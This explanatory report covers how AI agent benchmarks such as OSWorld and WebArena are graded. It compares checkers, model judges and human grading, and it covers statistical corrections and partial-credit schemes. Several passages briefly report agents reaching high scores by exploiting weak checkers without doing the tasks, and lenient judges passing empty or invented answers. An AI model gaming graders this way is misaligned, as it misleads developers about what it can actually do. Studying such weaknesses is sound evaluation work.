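WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. In one WebArena run, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker rejected the answer. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Lù and colleagues had already switched these runs to DuckDuckGo because the benchmark's usual search engine blocked automated browsers. A better way of comparing answers would fix only the first problem.

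One of the broken OSWorld tasks asked for the battery percentage to be visible, but the virtual machine had no battery information to display.

The audit found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena. This fits the perfect precision in the earlier study and is plausible, since a database field leaves less room for dispute than a sentence. But with only 24 runs, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong verdicts reaches about 14%. The interval for WebArena is wider, from about 10% to 42%, so the order of the benchmarks in the table could easily change with a larger sample.

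The 10.7% from Dong and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 44% from Lù and colleagues because the two figures have different denominators. Dong and colleagues counted rejected successes as a share of all rejected runs, while Lù and colleagues counted them as a share of all successes. As a share of rejected runs, the earlier study's figure is 130 of 909, or 14.3%. For WebArena alone, it is about 24%, compared with 21.7% in the audit by Dong and colleagues, and for VisualWebArena it is about 15%, compared with 13.0%. Different people judged the runs in the two studies, though the runs came from the same collection, so the similar results make it less likely that lenient experts explain most of the checkers' low recall.

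In 36 of the 122 genuine failures (29.5%), the main problem was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Any sensible judge would reject such a run, so a checker's mistakes are probably concentrated in runs where the agent worked competently. Screenshots helped models find those mistakes. GPT-5.5 identified 14 wrongly rejected runs with screenshots and 8 without, while Claude Sonnet identified 10 with them and 6 without.

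The audit sampled only runs that checkers had marked as failed, so it can't show how often checkers pass runs that actually failed. It therefore doesn't measure the checkers' precision or overall accuracy, and the 15.3% is not the share of all verdicts that are wrong.

### OSWorld before and after its repair

Checkers can also stop working when the websites they depend on change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser. Many of the checkers looked for a page element by its name in the page's code, and the websites had since changed those names. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS in that section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the estimate implies that the agent would have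 completed all 13 tasks if they had not been broken.

That analysis predates the repaired version. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the team behind OSWorld dealt with about 300 reported problems. Where possible, it changed the checker and left the task alone, so that scores would remain roughly comparable. Many repairs made the checkers accept more solutions:

- A task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The new checker allows either spacing for the empty line between them.
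- A task asked the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the second header row. Any sensible treatment now passes.
- The team had marked a change to the background in VS Code, a program for writing code, as impossible. Agents found an extension that could do it.

The team also made spreadsheet checkers ignore details such as a missing dollar sign, allowed a range of shades for each colour, and replaced some websites that blocked agents. They flagged tasks that might break again when a website changes.

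Companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, reported many of the problems. They have a strong reason to report a checker that wrongly fails their agent, but little reason to report one that wrongly passes it. Repairs based on these reports could therefore leave lenient checkers in place.

Cui and colleagues manually reviewed every run that the checkers had accepted on OSWorld-Verified and found none that had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone accounted for about 200 of those runs, so if even 2% of accepted runs were failures, the reviewers would very probably have found at least one. This assumes that they could recognise a failure when the decisive evidence was hidden in a file or setting.

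Two researchers who specialise in such agents independently reviewed the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that the checkers had failed. One judged 37 of them successful and the other 35, with 34 in common. Cui and colleagues overturned a checker's verdict only if both reviewers disagreed with it, so they overturned 34 of the roughly 160 rejections, or about 21%. Dong and colleagues found a lower rate of 14% for the same benchmark, but their sample of 57 is small enough that the difference could be chance.

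The mistakes resemble those that XLANG Lab had set out to repair. An agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, and the checker didn't recognise the result. Another task was to identify a photo of Mount Hua in China and rename the file after the mountain. The checker accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others, but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". In a third task, the agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the checker looked only at column C.

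The last case is debatable, unlike "Mount Huashan.jpg", because most people would expect the new column to go next to the others. A user might accept the file anyway or have to move the column before using it.

These corrections also raised the measured accuracy of VAGEN, the model judge that can operate the computer. On the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with the original checkers 83.1% of the time and with the corrected labels 92.9% of the time. The difference is about 35 runs, so VAGEN had accepted almost every run on which people overruled the checker. A study that uses a checker as its only reference will count these correct verdicts as the judge's errors.

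### Why better agents expose worse checkers

The share of recorded failures that are really successes depends on the agent as well as the checker. Suppose a checker never accepts a failed run. Let p be the agent's true success rate and r the checker's recall. Then

share of rejected runs that succeeded = p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr)

The audit of OSWorld-Verified implies a recall of about 86% for the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With r fixed at 0.85, the share grows quickly as agents improve:

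| True success rate | Rejected runs that really succeeded |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 57% |

Real checkers' recall varies between agents. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent, Cui and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that about 30 of 280 rejected runs, or 11%, were successes. This is about half the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the checkers' recall was lower for UI-TARS, at about 73%.

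When an agent is weak, a developer can trust most of its recorded failures. But if an agent succeeds nine times out of ten, more than half of its recorded failures could be checker errors, and the developer would waste time trying to fix behavior that was already correct. A checker's error rate on failures, measured with agents from 2025, may therefore be much too low for today's agents, even if the checker has not changed.

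### Failed runs that checkers accept

Fewer researchers have reviewed the runs that checkers accepted, and their results depend heavily on the benchmark. Cui and colleagues found no false positives on OSWorld-Verified. On WebArena, Lù and colleagues' labels imply that 17 of the 81 accepted runs had failed.

Part of the reason may be that WebArena's tests often check less. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's documentation for a repaired version of the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that has to retrieve some data but only opens the page where the data is. The original checker looked at the web address and passed the run, although the user would have received no answer. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared the older style of checker with the repaired one in preliminary experiments and found that the older one had also passed some runs with invented information or badly formatted answers,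 but it gives no count.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's checkers inflate agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. One fault is that a "must include" match ignores everything else in the answer. Another is that on impossible tasks, where the expected answer is "N/A", the model that compares the answers accepted an empty reply, so an agent that returned nothing could pass.

This estimate is compatible with the finding that checkers understate success. Of the 310 WebArena runs that Lù and colleagues used for testing, the checkers wrongly accepted 17 (5.5%) and wrongly rejected 55 (17.7%). Wrong acceptances could become more common if developers train agents directly on a checker's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues show that agents can get high scores on some benchmarks by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring without doing the tasks.

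A checker can also wrongly pass a run if its author didn't think to test for damage. If an agent adds the right product to a cart but deletes another, a checker that looks only for the right product will pass the run. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that checkers also test parts of the environment that should have stayed the same.

### How the repaired WebArena works

*WebArena Verified*, presented at a workshop in December 2025, keeps the original websites but changes how checkers score a run. The team reviewed all 812 tasks, repaired faulty tests and reworded ambiguous instructions. It reports about 11% fewer false negatives for the one agent it evaluated.

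The agent now has to return its answer in a fixed format. In one field, it states whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. In another, it reports success or a specific type of error, such as missing permission, instead of a general "N/A". Retrieved data goes in a separate field, so the checker doesn't have to find it in a sentence like the one about Acadia.

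The checker then converts the data to a standard form before comparing it. In one task, the agent has to count a shop's successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The example answer contains "Jan", "Feb" and "March", which the checker converts to full month names in lower case so that they match the reference. It treats dates, currencies and coordinates in a similar way and no longer asks a model whether two answers mean the same thing.

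For actions, the checker reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the website. The log records the address of each request, whether the browser was fetching or sending data, and whether the request succeeded. If the task is to open a to-do list, the checker looks for a request to the list's address. This test keeps working if the site's designers move a button. Using the log also allows ServiceNow to offer scoring without a running website, so a researcher who finds a fault in a checker can correct it and rescore old runs.

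The fixed format makes verdicts more consistent, but partly by adding a requirement that users don't have. An agent that completes a task but mislabels what it did would presumably fail, even though the user would never see the label.

Repaired benchmarks need maintenance too. *Web$hell* (October 2026) tested agents on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 needed could not be downloaded. The "Hard" subset, a smaller set of difficult tasks, had 137 tasks in the workshop paper but has 258 in the installable release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), so a score on it means little without the version.

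Some agent developers repair benchmarks themselves. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks with faulty labels and used model judges to allow harmless differences in wording and to catch wrong answers that happen to contain the right text. These changes may be improvements, but the developers were scoring their own agent. XLANG Lab warns that scores stop being comparable when everyone keeps a private version of a benchmark, and that some people modify tasks to get higher scores. It now offers to run agents on its own platform and publish the results.

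### What checkers do better than people

A checker that doesn't call a model will give the same verdict every time it reads the same final state. People can change their minds, and the Universal Verifier's results varied even with identical prompts. Repeatable verdicts make it easier to see whether a new version of an agent has improved, even if the checker is too strict, as long as it wrongly fails about the same number of good runs from each version. The comparison also depends on resetting the environment between runs, because changes left by one run on WebArena can affect the next.

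Checkers can also read information that doesn't appear in screenshots, and VAGEN's results suggest how much this matters. Across its runs, the judge used shell commands 920 times to look for evidence such as files, processes and settings. When Cui and colleagues removed all its tools for inspecting the computer, its agreement with the checkers fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

An automatic checker can't detect why an agent stopped, so it may fail the agent for skipping a step the user had asked it to skip, as in the freelancing task with the cautious older user.

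Automatic checkers take little effort to run but a lot of work to write and maintain. XLANG Lab's team spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before the first release, then hundreds more on maintenance. Repairing the benchmark took about ten people roughly two months. The team concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

If the ten people worked full-time, the first checks and the repair took about 3,600 hours in total. At 7 minutes per verdict, the average in the coding study by Zhuge and colleagues, one grader could judge about 31,000 runs in that time, enough to test roughly 80 agents on all 369 OSWorld tasks. A benchmark that many companies use for years will easily exceed that number, but a team comparing three agents on its own tasks would spend much less time grading the runs by hand than writing and repairing automatic checks.

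In one experiment, Cui and colleagues used model judges to train an agent on 6,000 computer-generated tasks. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, which required 96,000 verdicts. A person would need about 11,000 hours to give that many. Even the initial checks at OSWorld took more than an hour per task, so checking 6,000 checkers of similar quality would take over 6,000 hours, in addition to the time needed to write them.

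## How much can the choice of judge change a benchmark score?

An agent that actually completes 30% of its tasks can score 54% with one published judge and 21% with another, based on the judges' measured error rates. When researchers have scored the same runs in two or three ways, the results have differed by similar amounts, and the agents' ranking has sometimes changed.

### From error rates to a score

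A judge accepts a run either because the agent succeeded and the judge recognised it, or because the agent failed and the judge was wrong. If θ is the agent's true success rate, FNR the judge's false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate, then on average

reported rate = θ × (1 − FNR) + (1 − θ) × FPR

On the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues' experts labelled, the WebVoyager judge had a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 24%. For an agent with a true rate of 30%, that gives

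0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.228 + 0.315 = 0.543

More than half of the runs counted as successes in this 54% would be failures. On the same runs, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 32%, which gives a score of 0.204 + 0.007 = 0.211, or 21%. The table repeats the calculation for other agents and adds WebJudge, whose rates were 22% and 33%.

| True success rate | WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) |
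|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 27% | 8% |
| 30% | 54% | 36% | 21% |
| 60% | 64% | 49% | 41% |
| 90% | 73% | 63% | 61% |

When an agent's real success rate improves from 10% to 90%, the rate reported with the WebVoyager judge rises by only 25 points. Each point of real improvement raises the reported rate by 1 − FNR − FPR points, a quantity called Youden's index, or J. J is 0.67 for the Universal Verifier and 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge, so a real gain of 10 points shows up as about 7 points with the first and about 3 with the second, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

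Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates the success rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones. The judge's errors cancel out when an agent's true success rate equals FPR ÷ (FPR + FNR), where FPR and FNR are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. That point is 65% for the WebVoyager judge, which would overstate any agent below it, and only 3% for the Universal Verifier, which would therefore understate almost every agent.

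A judge with the same error rates for every agent would shrink the gaps between their scores but, on average, keep them in the right order. Two agents can swap places only by chance or because the judge's error rates differ between them.

### Scores and rankings that changed

Lù and colleagues published success rates for four agents according to their experts, their GPT-4o judge and the benchmarks' own checkers. These are the figures for WebArena:

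| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both the checker and the model judge put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The checker scored GPT-4o 17 points lower than the experts did, and Qwen2.5-VL only 4 points lower. It also reduced Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-VL from 22 points to 1. The checker reversed the experts' order of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL on these runs, but each of the three agents attempted only 78 tasks, so even the experts' 9-point gap could be chance and might not show which agent would do better on new tasks.

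Scores also vary widely between model judges. Rosset and colleagues rescored runs by Fara-7B and an agent built on GPT-5, then compared the new scores with those from each benchmark's own judge.

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
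| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |

GPT-5 comes first every time, but its lead on WebVoyager is 16 points with one judge and 33 with the other. The original WebVoyager judge accepted 72% of the GPT-5 runs that the Universal Verifier rejected. Since the Universal Verifier tends to reject good runs, the true score may well be between the two judges' scores.

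Changing only the model inside a judge can have a similar effect. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that Operator scored 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web when people graded it, 71.8% when WebJudge used GPT-4o, and 58.3% when WebJudge used o4-mini. Browser Use ranked fourth of six agents in the human grading, third with GPT-4o, fifth with o4-mini and last with WebJudge-7B. Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 took the top two places under every judge. The other four agents were within 3 points of each other in the human grading, so small differences in the judge's errors were enough to reorder them.

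The cut-off a judge uses for success can also change the score. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models that estimate the probability that a run succeeded, and counted any estimate above 0.5 as a success. It used 292 runs from AgentRewardBench, of which 32% had succeeded. The published precision and recall imply a success rate of 42% when Kev-4B is the judge and 19% when Jev 1.14 is. A different cut-off would change both figures, even with the same models.

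In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 human-graded runs by four phone-operating agents on six benchmarks to find out which kinds of judge rank agents well. They combined six judging methods with five models and measured how closely each of the 30 resulting judges reproduced the human ordering of success rates. A judge's accuracy strongly predicted how well it matched that ordering (a correlation of 0.89), but its precision didn't predict it at all (0.00), so a strict judge with high precision can still rank agents badly. The ordering covered all 24 pairings of agent and benchmark, so some of the 0.89 may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

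### Why Operator fell from almost 90% to 61%

OpenAI reported a success rate close to 90% for Operator on WebVoyager, but human graders then gave it 61% on Online-Mind2Web. The tasks also differed, so not all of the drop can be attributed to a lenient judge.

The Online-Mind2Web paper tested how hard the tasks in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web were with a very simple agent, which typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer. People graded its work on 100 tasks from each benchmark. It completed 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Operator was started on the relevant website and told not to use Google Search, to prevent it from taking the same shortcut.

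The judge probably contributed too. The WebVoyager judge often accepted runs on the basis of a false closing message, and Browser Use's published WebVoyager score came from that judge. If Operator's 90% score did too, some of the runs counted as successes would have been false positives.

No one has scored Operator's runs on both benchmarks with the same judge, but figures from Rosset and colleagues roughly separate the effect of the judge from that of the tasks for two other agents, GPT-5 and Fara-7B. On WebVoyager, switching to the stricter Universal Verifier lowers GPT-5's score by 20 points and Fara-7B's by 37. Keeping that judge and switching to the harder Online-Mind2Web tasks lowers each score by another 22 points. Fara-7B's larger drop with the change of judge is to be expected, since the weaker agent had more failures for the lenient judge to accept. This comparison assumes that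 the Universal Verifier is about equally strict on both benchmarks.

### Correcting a score

Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

θ = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (1 − FNR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the WebVoyager judge's 54.3%, it gives (0.543 − 0.45) ÷ 0.31 = 0.30, the true rate in the example.

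The formula divides by J, which is small for a poor judge, so any error in the inputs is magnified in the corrected score. If the false positive rate were 40% instead of the measured 45%, the corrected score would be 40% instead of 30%. The rate was measured on only about 59 failed runs, so an error of 5 points is quite likely.

Lee and colleagues calculate how many hand-labelled examples it takes to estimate a judge's error rates precisely. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, and reports a score of 30%. Even with unlimited judged runs, a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide would require about 200 labels.

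A team with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of successes among 200 randomly chosen runs. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to get more than about 85% of each right for its corrected score to be more precise than this hand-graded score. Their formula also works for unequal error rates. For an agent with a true success rate of 30%, a team using the Universal Verifier, at its measured error rates, would need about a quarter fewer labels than grading by hand for the same precision. With the WebVoyager judge, it would need about 11 times as many labels as grading by hand.

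### Why error rates don't carry over

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new runs as on the labelled ones. The WebVoyager scores above show what can happen when a team takes the rates from the 140 WebTailBench runs and applies them to another benchmark:

| Agent | Judge | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | WebVoyager judge | 90.6% | 147% |
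| GPT-5 | Universal Verifier | 71.0% | 104% |
| Fara-7B | WebVoyager judge | 74.6% | 95% |
| Fara-7B | Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 55% |

No agent can complete 104% of its tasks, but that figure could be due to sampling error, because the Universal Verifier's false negative rate comes from about 81 successful runs and could easily be a few points too high. The 147% is much too large to explain this way. A judge that rejects 24% of successes would accept only 76% of a perfect agent's runs. This judge accepted 90.6%, so it must have been more lenient on these runs. Fara-7B's two corrected scores are both possible, but they differ by 40 points for the same runs.

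Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. Let s be the share of successes that the judge accepts and t the share of failures that it rejects. If s₀, t₀ and J₀ come from the labelled runs, and s and t describe the new agent's runs, the corrected score will be wrong by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] ÷ J₀

Suppose the Universal Verifier accepts 80% of an agent's successes instead of the 68% measured earlier, and its false positive rate stays at 1%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, a correction that still uses the 68% figure gives a score of 94%, which is 14 points too high (0.80 × 0.12 ÷ 0.67).

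A judge's error rate can differ between agents even if it doesn't know which agent it is grading, because it may find some runs harder to grade than others. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which they did not rerun, in which a GPT-4o judge accepted 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs and 36% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps could still have more of its successes rejected. In the same analysis, correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents left errors ranging from −19 to +10 points.

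Correcting two agents' scores with the same judge error rates can make a misleading comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points lower after the Rogan–Gladen correction, with a 95% interval well below zero. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well for Qwen (J = 0.38) but hardly at all for Gemma (J = 0.09). These were exam answers, not agent runs, but the formula has the same weakness for both.

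### Hand-grading a sample of the same runs

If people grade a random sample of each agent's own runs, there is no need to borrow error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small labelled sample like this with a model's predictions for everything else. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average score on all runs and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the sample.

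Suppose a judge accepts 163 of an agent's 300 runs, or 54.3%. People grade a random sample of 60 runs and accept 18 (30%), while the judge accepted 34 of the same 60 (56.7%). The judge's acceptance rate on the sample was 26.7 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the agent's success rate is 54.3 − 26.7 = 27.6%.

That version gives a poor judge too much influence. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adds only part of what the judge contributes:

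estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. With the WebVoyager judge's error rates, the best λ here would be about 0.26, giving an estimate of 30 + 0.26 × (54.3 − 56.7) = 29.4%. If the judge were useless, λ would be zero and the estimate would be the human rate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

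Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled examples have a different success rate from the runs under test, whereas Rogan–Gladen doesn't. This is true if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, which the evidence above gives reason to doubt. The bias also disappears if the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs under test, but then every new agent needs new labels.

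The number of human labels a judge saves depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For an agent with a true success rate of 30%, the error rates from the 140 runs imply a squared correlation of about 0.57 for the Universal Verifier, 0.19 for WebJudge and 0.08 for the WebVoyager judge. With many judged runs, the Universal Verifier would therefore save more than half of the labels and the WebVoyager judge less than a tenth.

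Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction. Even with 60 labels, a weak judge leaves an uncertainty of about 12 points in either direction when the true rate is 30%.

Ameur and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a random human audit in a partly simulated benchmark of four agents whose runs differed in how hard they were to judge. The correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With the audit of the same runs, the average error for any agent stayed below 0.3 points. They designed the simulation to expose the correction's errors, so 24.5 points shows how large those errors can get rather than their usual size.

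### Choosing which runs people grade

If two judges disagree about a run, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to have people grade those runs first. But grading only the disagreements misses every mistake that both judges make. In an analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, judges' errors on AgentRewardBench tended to coincide even among runs of similar length.

The remedy is for people to also grade a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree, and to give those runs more weight. Say two judges disagree on 60 of 300 runs. People grade all 60 and accept 25, then grade a random 40 of the 240 on which the judges agree and accept 12. Each of those 40 represents six runs, so the estimated success rate is (25 + 12 × 6) ÷ 300, or about 32%. This weighting is valid only because the team knows each run's chance of being chosen.

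The gain from targeting may be small. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a plain random sample had only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation. A small team might reasonably prefer the random sample, which is easier to do correctly.

Repeated votes from one judge can't replace human labels. If the judge is wrong about a certain kind of run 60% of the time, the majority of many votes will be wrong about it almost every time.

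Teams also need to decide in advance when to stop grading. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only about 54% of cases, so a team that stops as soon as the result looks good can easily be misled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation also assumes a fixed sampling plan. Teams that use earlier results to choose the next run need methods designed for adaptive sampling.

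### What a published score should include

Operator's "WebJudge" score varies by more than 13 points depending on which model does the judging, so the score is ambiguous unless the report names the model. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a single judging method varied by 5.6 to 10.5 points between models. A useful report therefore gives the judge's method, exact model version and instructions, the number of screenshots it received and any cut-off. Publishing the agent's runs also lets others rescore them with a better judge.

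Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected, where the labelled examples came from, and what the judge's error rates and J were, with intervals. For comparisons, reports should give J separately for each agent. If the values differ clearly, applying one shared correction is unsafe. Similar values don't guarantee that it is safe. In Fiedler's maths comparison, the corrected result was wrong with high statistical confidence, even though the data were consistent with no difference in J.

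Intervals are still rare. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. An interval based on raw verdicts can mislead, because judging more runs narrows it around the wrong number. A corrected interval should include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, does this by recalculating its Rogan–Gladen estimate 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. It also states that it assumes the judge's error rates are constant.

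Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when tasks are related. Many WebArena tasks are versions of the same template, and an agent that fails one will often fail the others. Ameur and colleagues simulated this problem with eight equally good systems and tasks in groups of ten. Treating every task as independent produced a false difference between systems in 19% of trials, and accounting for the groups reduced this to 3.5%.

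Ameur and colleagues also propose publishing the range of ranks supported by the data for each agent, instead of a single rank. On Online-Mind2Web, the 5-point gap between Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 could be due to chance with only 300 tasks, so both would be listed as first to second. The other four agents would be listed as third to sixth, so Browser Use's moves between third and last would no longer look like a change in the results.

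## How are partial success and very long runs graded?

A developer learns less from a single pass-or-fail grade as tasks get longer. OSWorld's original tasks take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 steps for each. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow the employer's guide, match receipts in an inbox to bank charges, find employee details in an old report and react to an email that arrives while it is working. Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that gets one attachment wrong receives the same grade as an agent that never opens the form.

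If an agent gets each of a task's 27 parts right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole task only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). Another agent with the same success rate might complete a quarter of its tasks perfectly and achieve nothing on the rest. The two agents need different repairs, but their success rates don't show this. Long runs are also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the best-scoring set-up, so a full test cost roughly $7,800 and produced only 108 yes-or-no results.

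### Checkpoints in the final state

Yuan and colleagues divide each task's score among an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Checkers test all of them against the final state, in no fixed order, so an agent can take any valid route. When a program can't judge something, such as whether an email suits its context, a model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist. The model's answers make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of any one task's score.

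Two people completed every task before the team accepted it, and several agents attempted it. The team then looked for cases where the checkers gave undeserved credit or rejected good work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a checker that tests only the stops along the way would also accept a driving route. To validate the model's part in the grading, Yuan and colleagues prepared three states for each of 20 tasks and compared four models' judgments with human labels. Agreement ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, and they chose the best of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure agreement on narrow questions about a fixed state, not whether a person would agree that a task with full marks was done.

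The June 2026 release produced these scores, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The top three could take several actions per step. The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 depends on the column, although with 108 tasks even the 5-point gap in completed tasks could be due to chance. In the team's analysis by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, but partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

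Yuan and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different releases. The judge can also differ between evaluations. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen3.7-Plus both to run and to evaluate the agent, so its OSWorld 2.0 scores may not be comparable with the official ones.

### Separate verdicts on separate requirements

Checkpoints of this kind require control over the websites, which Yuan and colleagues get by hosting 31 of their own. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the live web and uses a rubric instead. Its 200 tasks, many assembled from people's browsing histories, average 6.1 criteria each. A small Gemini model judges one criterion at a time, given every screenshot and the full list of actions. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the criteria on average, and all of them on 44.5% of the tasks.

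To validate this, annotators marked the same criteria on 120 runs by Opus 4.6. The team also tested WebJudge, which gives one verdict on the whole run.

| Verdict | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, whole run | 0.51 | 75.2% |
| Rubric judge, each criterion | 0.79 | 92.3% |
| Rubric judge, all criteria met | 0.85 | 92.6% |

The comparison favours the rubric judge because success meant meeting every criterion on a list that the rubric judge had and WebJudge didn't. If the list left out something the user wanted, agreement between the rubric judge and people wouldn't show it. The authors reviewed every criterion, which makes large omissions less likely, but a kappa of 0.85 mainly shows that a model can apply a given checklist much as people do.

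The grading method also affected the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 under WebJudge, by 25.0% to 21.5%, but GPT-5.4 scored higher under the rubric, by 33.5% to 31.0%. Both gaps are small for 200 tasks.

### Labels for every step

A rubric can tell a developer which requirement the agent missed, but not at which step things went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro*, which researchers at NVIDIA released in September 2026, covers this with 67,264 human labels on runs of 305 tasks. A model split the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and people corrected the lists. The subgoals form a chain, so an agent has to finish one before it can start on the next. For each step of a run, annotators answer four questions:

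1. Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. Can the agent achieve that subgoal in this environment?
3. Did the step make visible progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

In the guidelines' example, the agent has four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. Clicking "New Slide" belongs to the second subgoal and completes it if the slide appears. Checking afterwards that the slide is there usually counts as neither progress nor completion.

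A reviewer labels the same run without seeing the annotator's work, compares the two versions and sends the task back if they differ on more than 5% of steps. Kappa between annotator and reviewer was 0.99 for the subgoal, 0.85 for feasibility, 0.87 for progress and 0.94 for completion. An annotator took 5 to 20 hours to label one run.

The model judge does this much more cheaply. In an early design, the team asked a model separately about every combination of step and subgoal, which can mean thousands of calls for one run. The final judge receives the whole run, including up to hundreds of screenshots, in a single request and returns all four labels for every step. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the 305 runs for about $250, or 82 cents per run.

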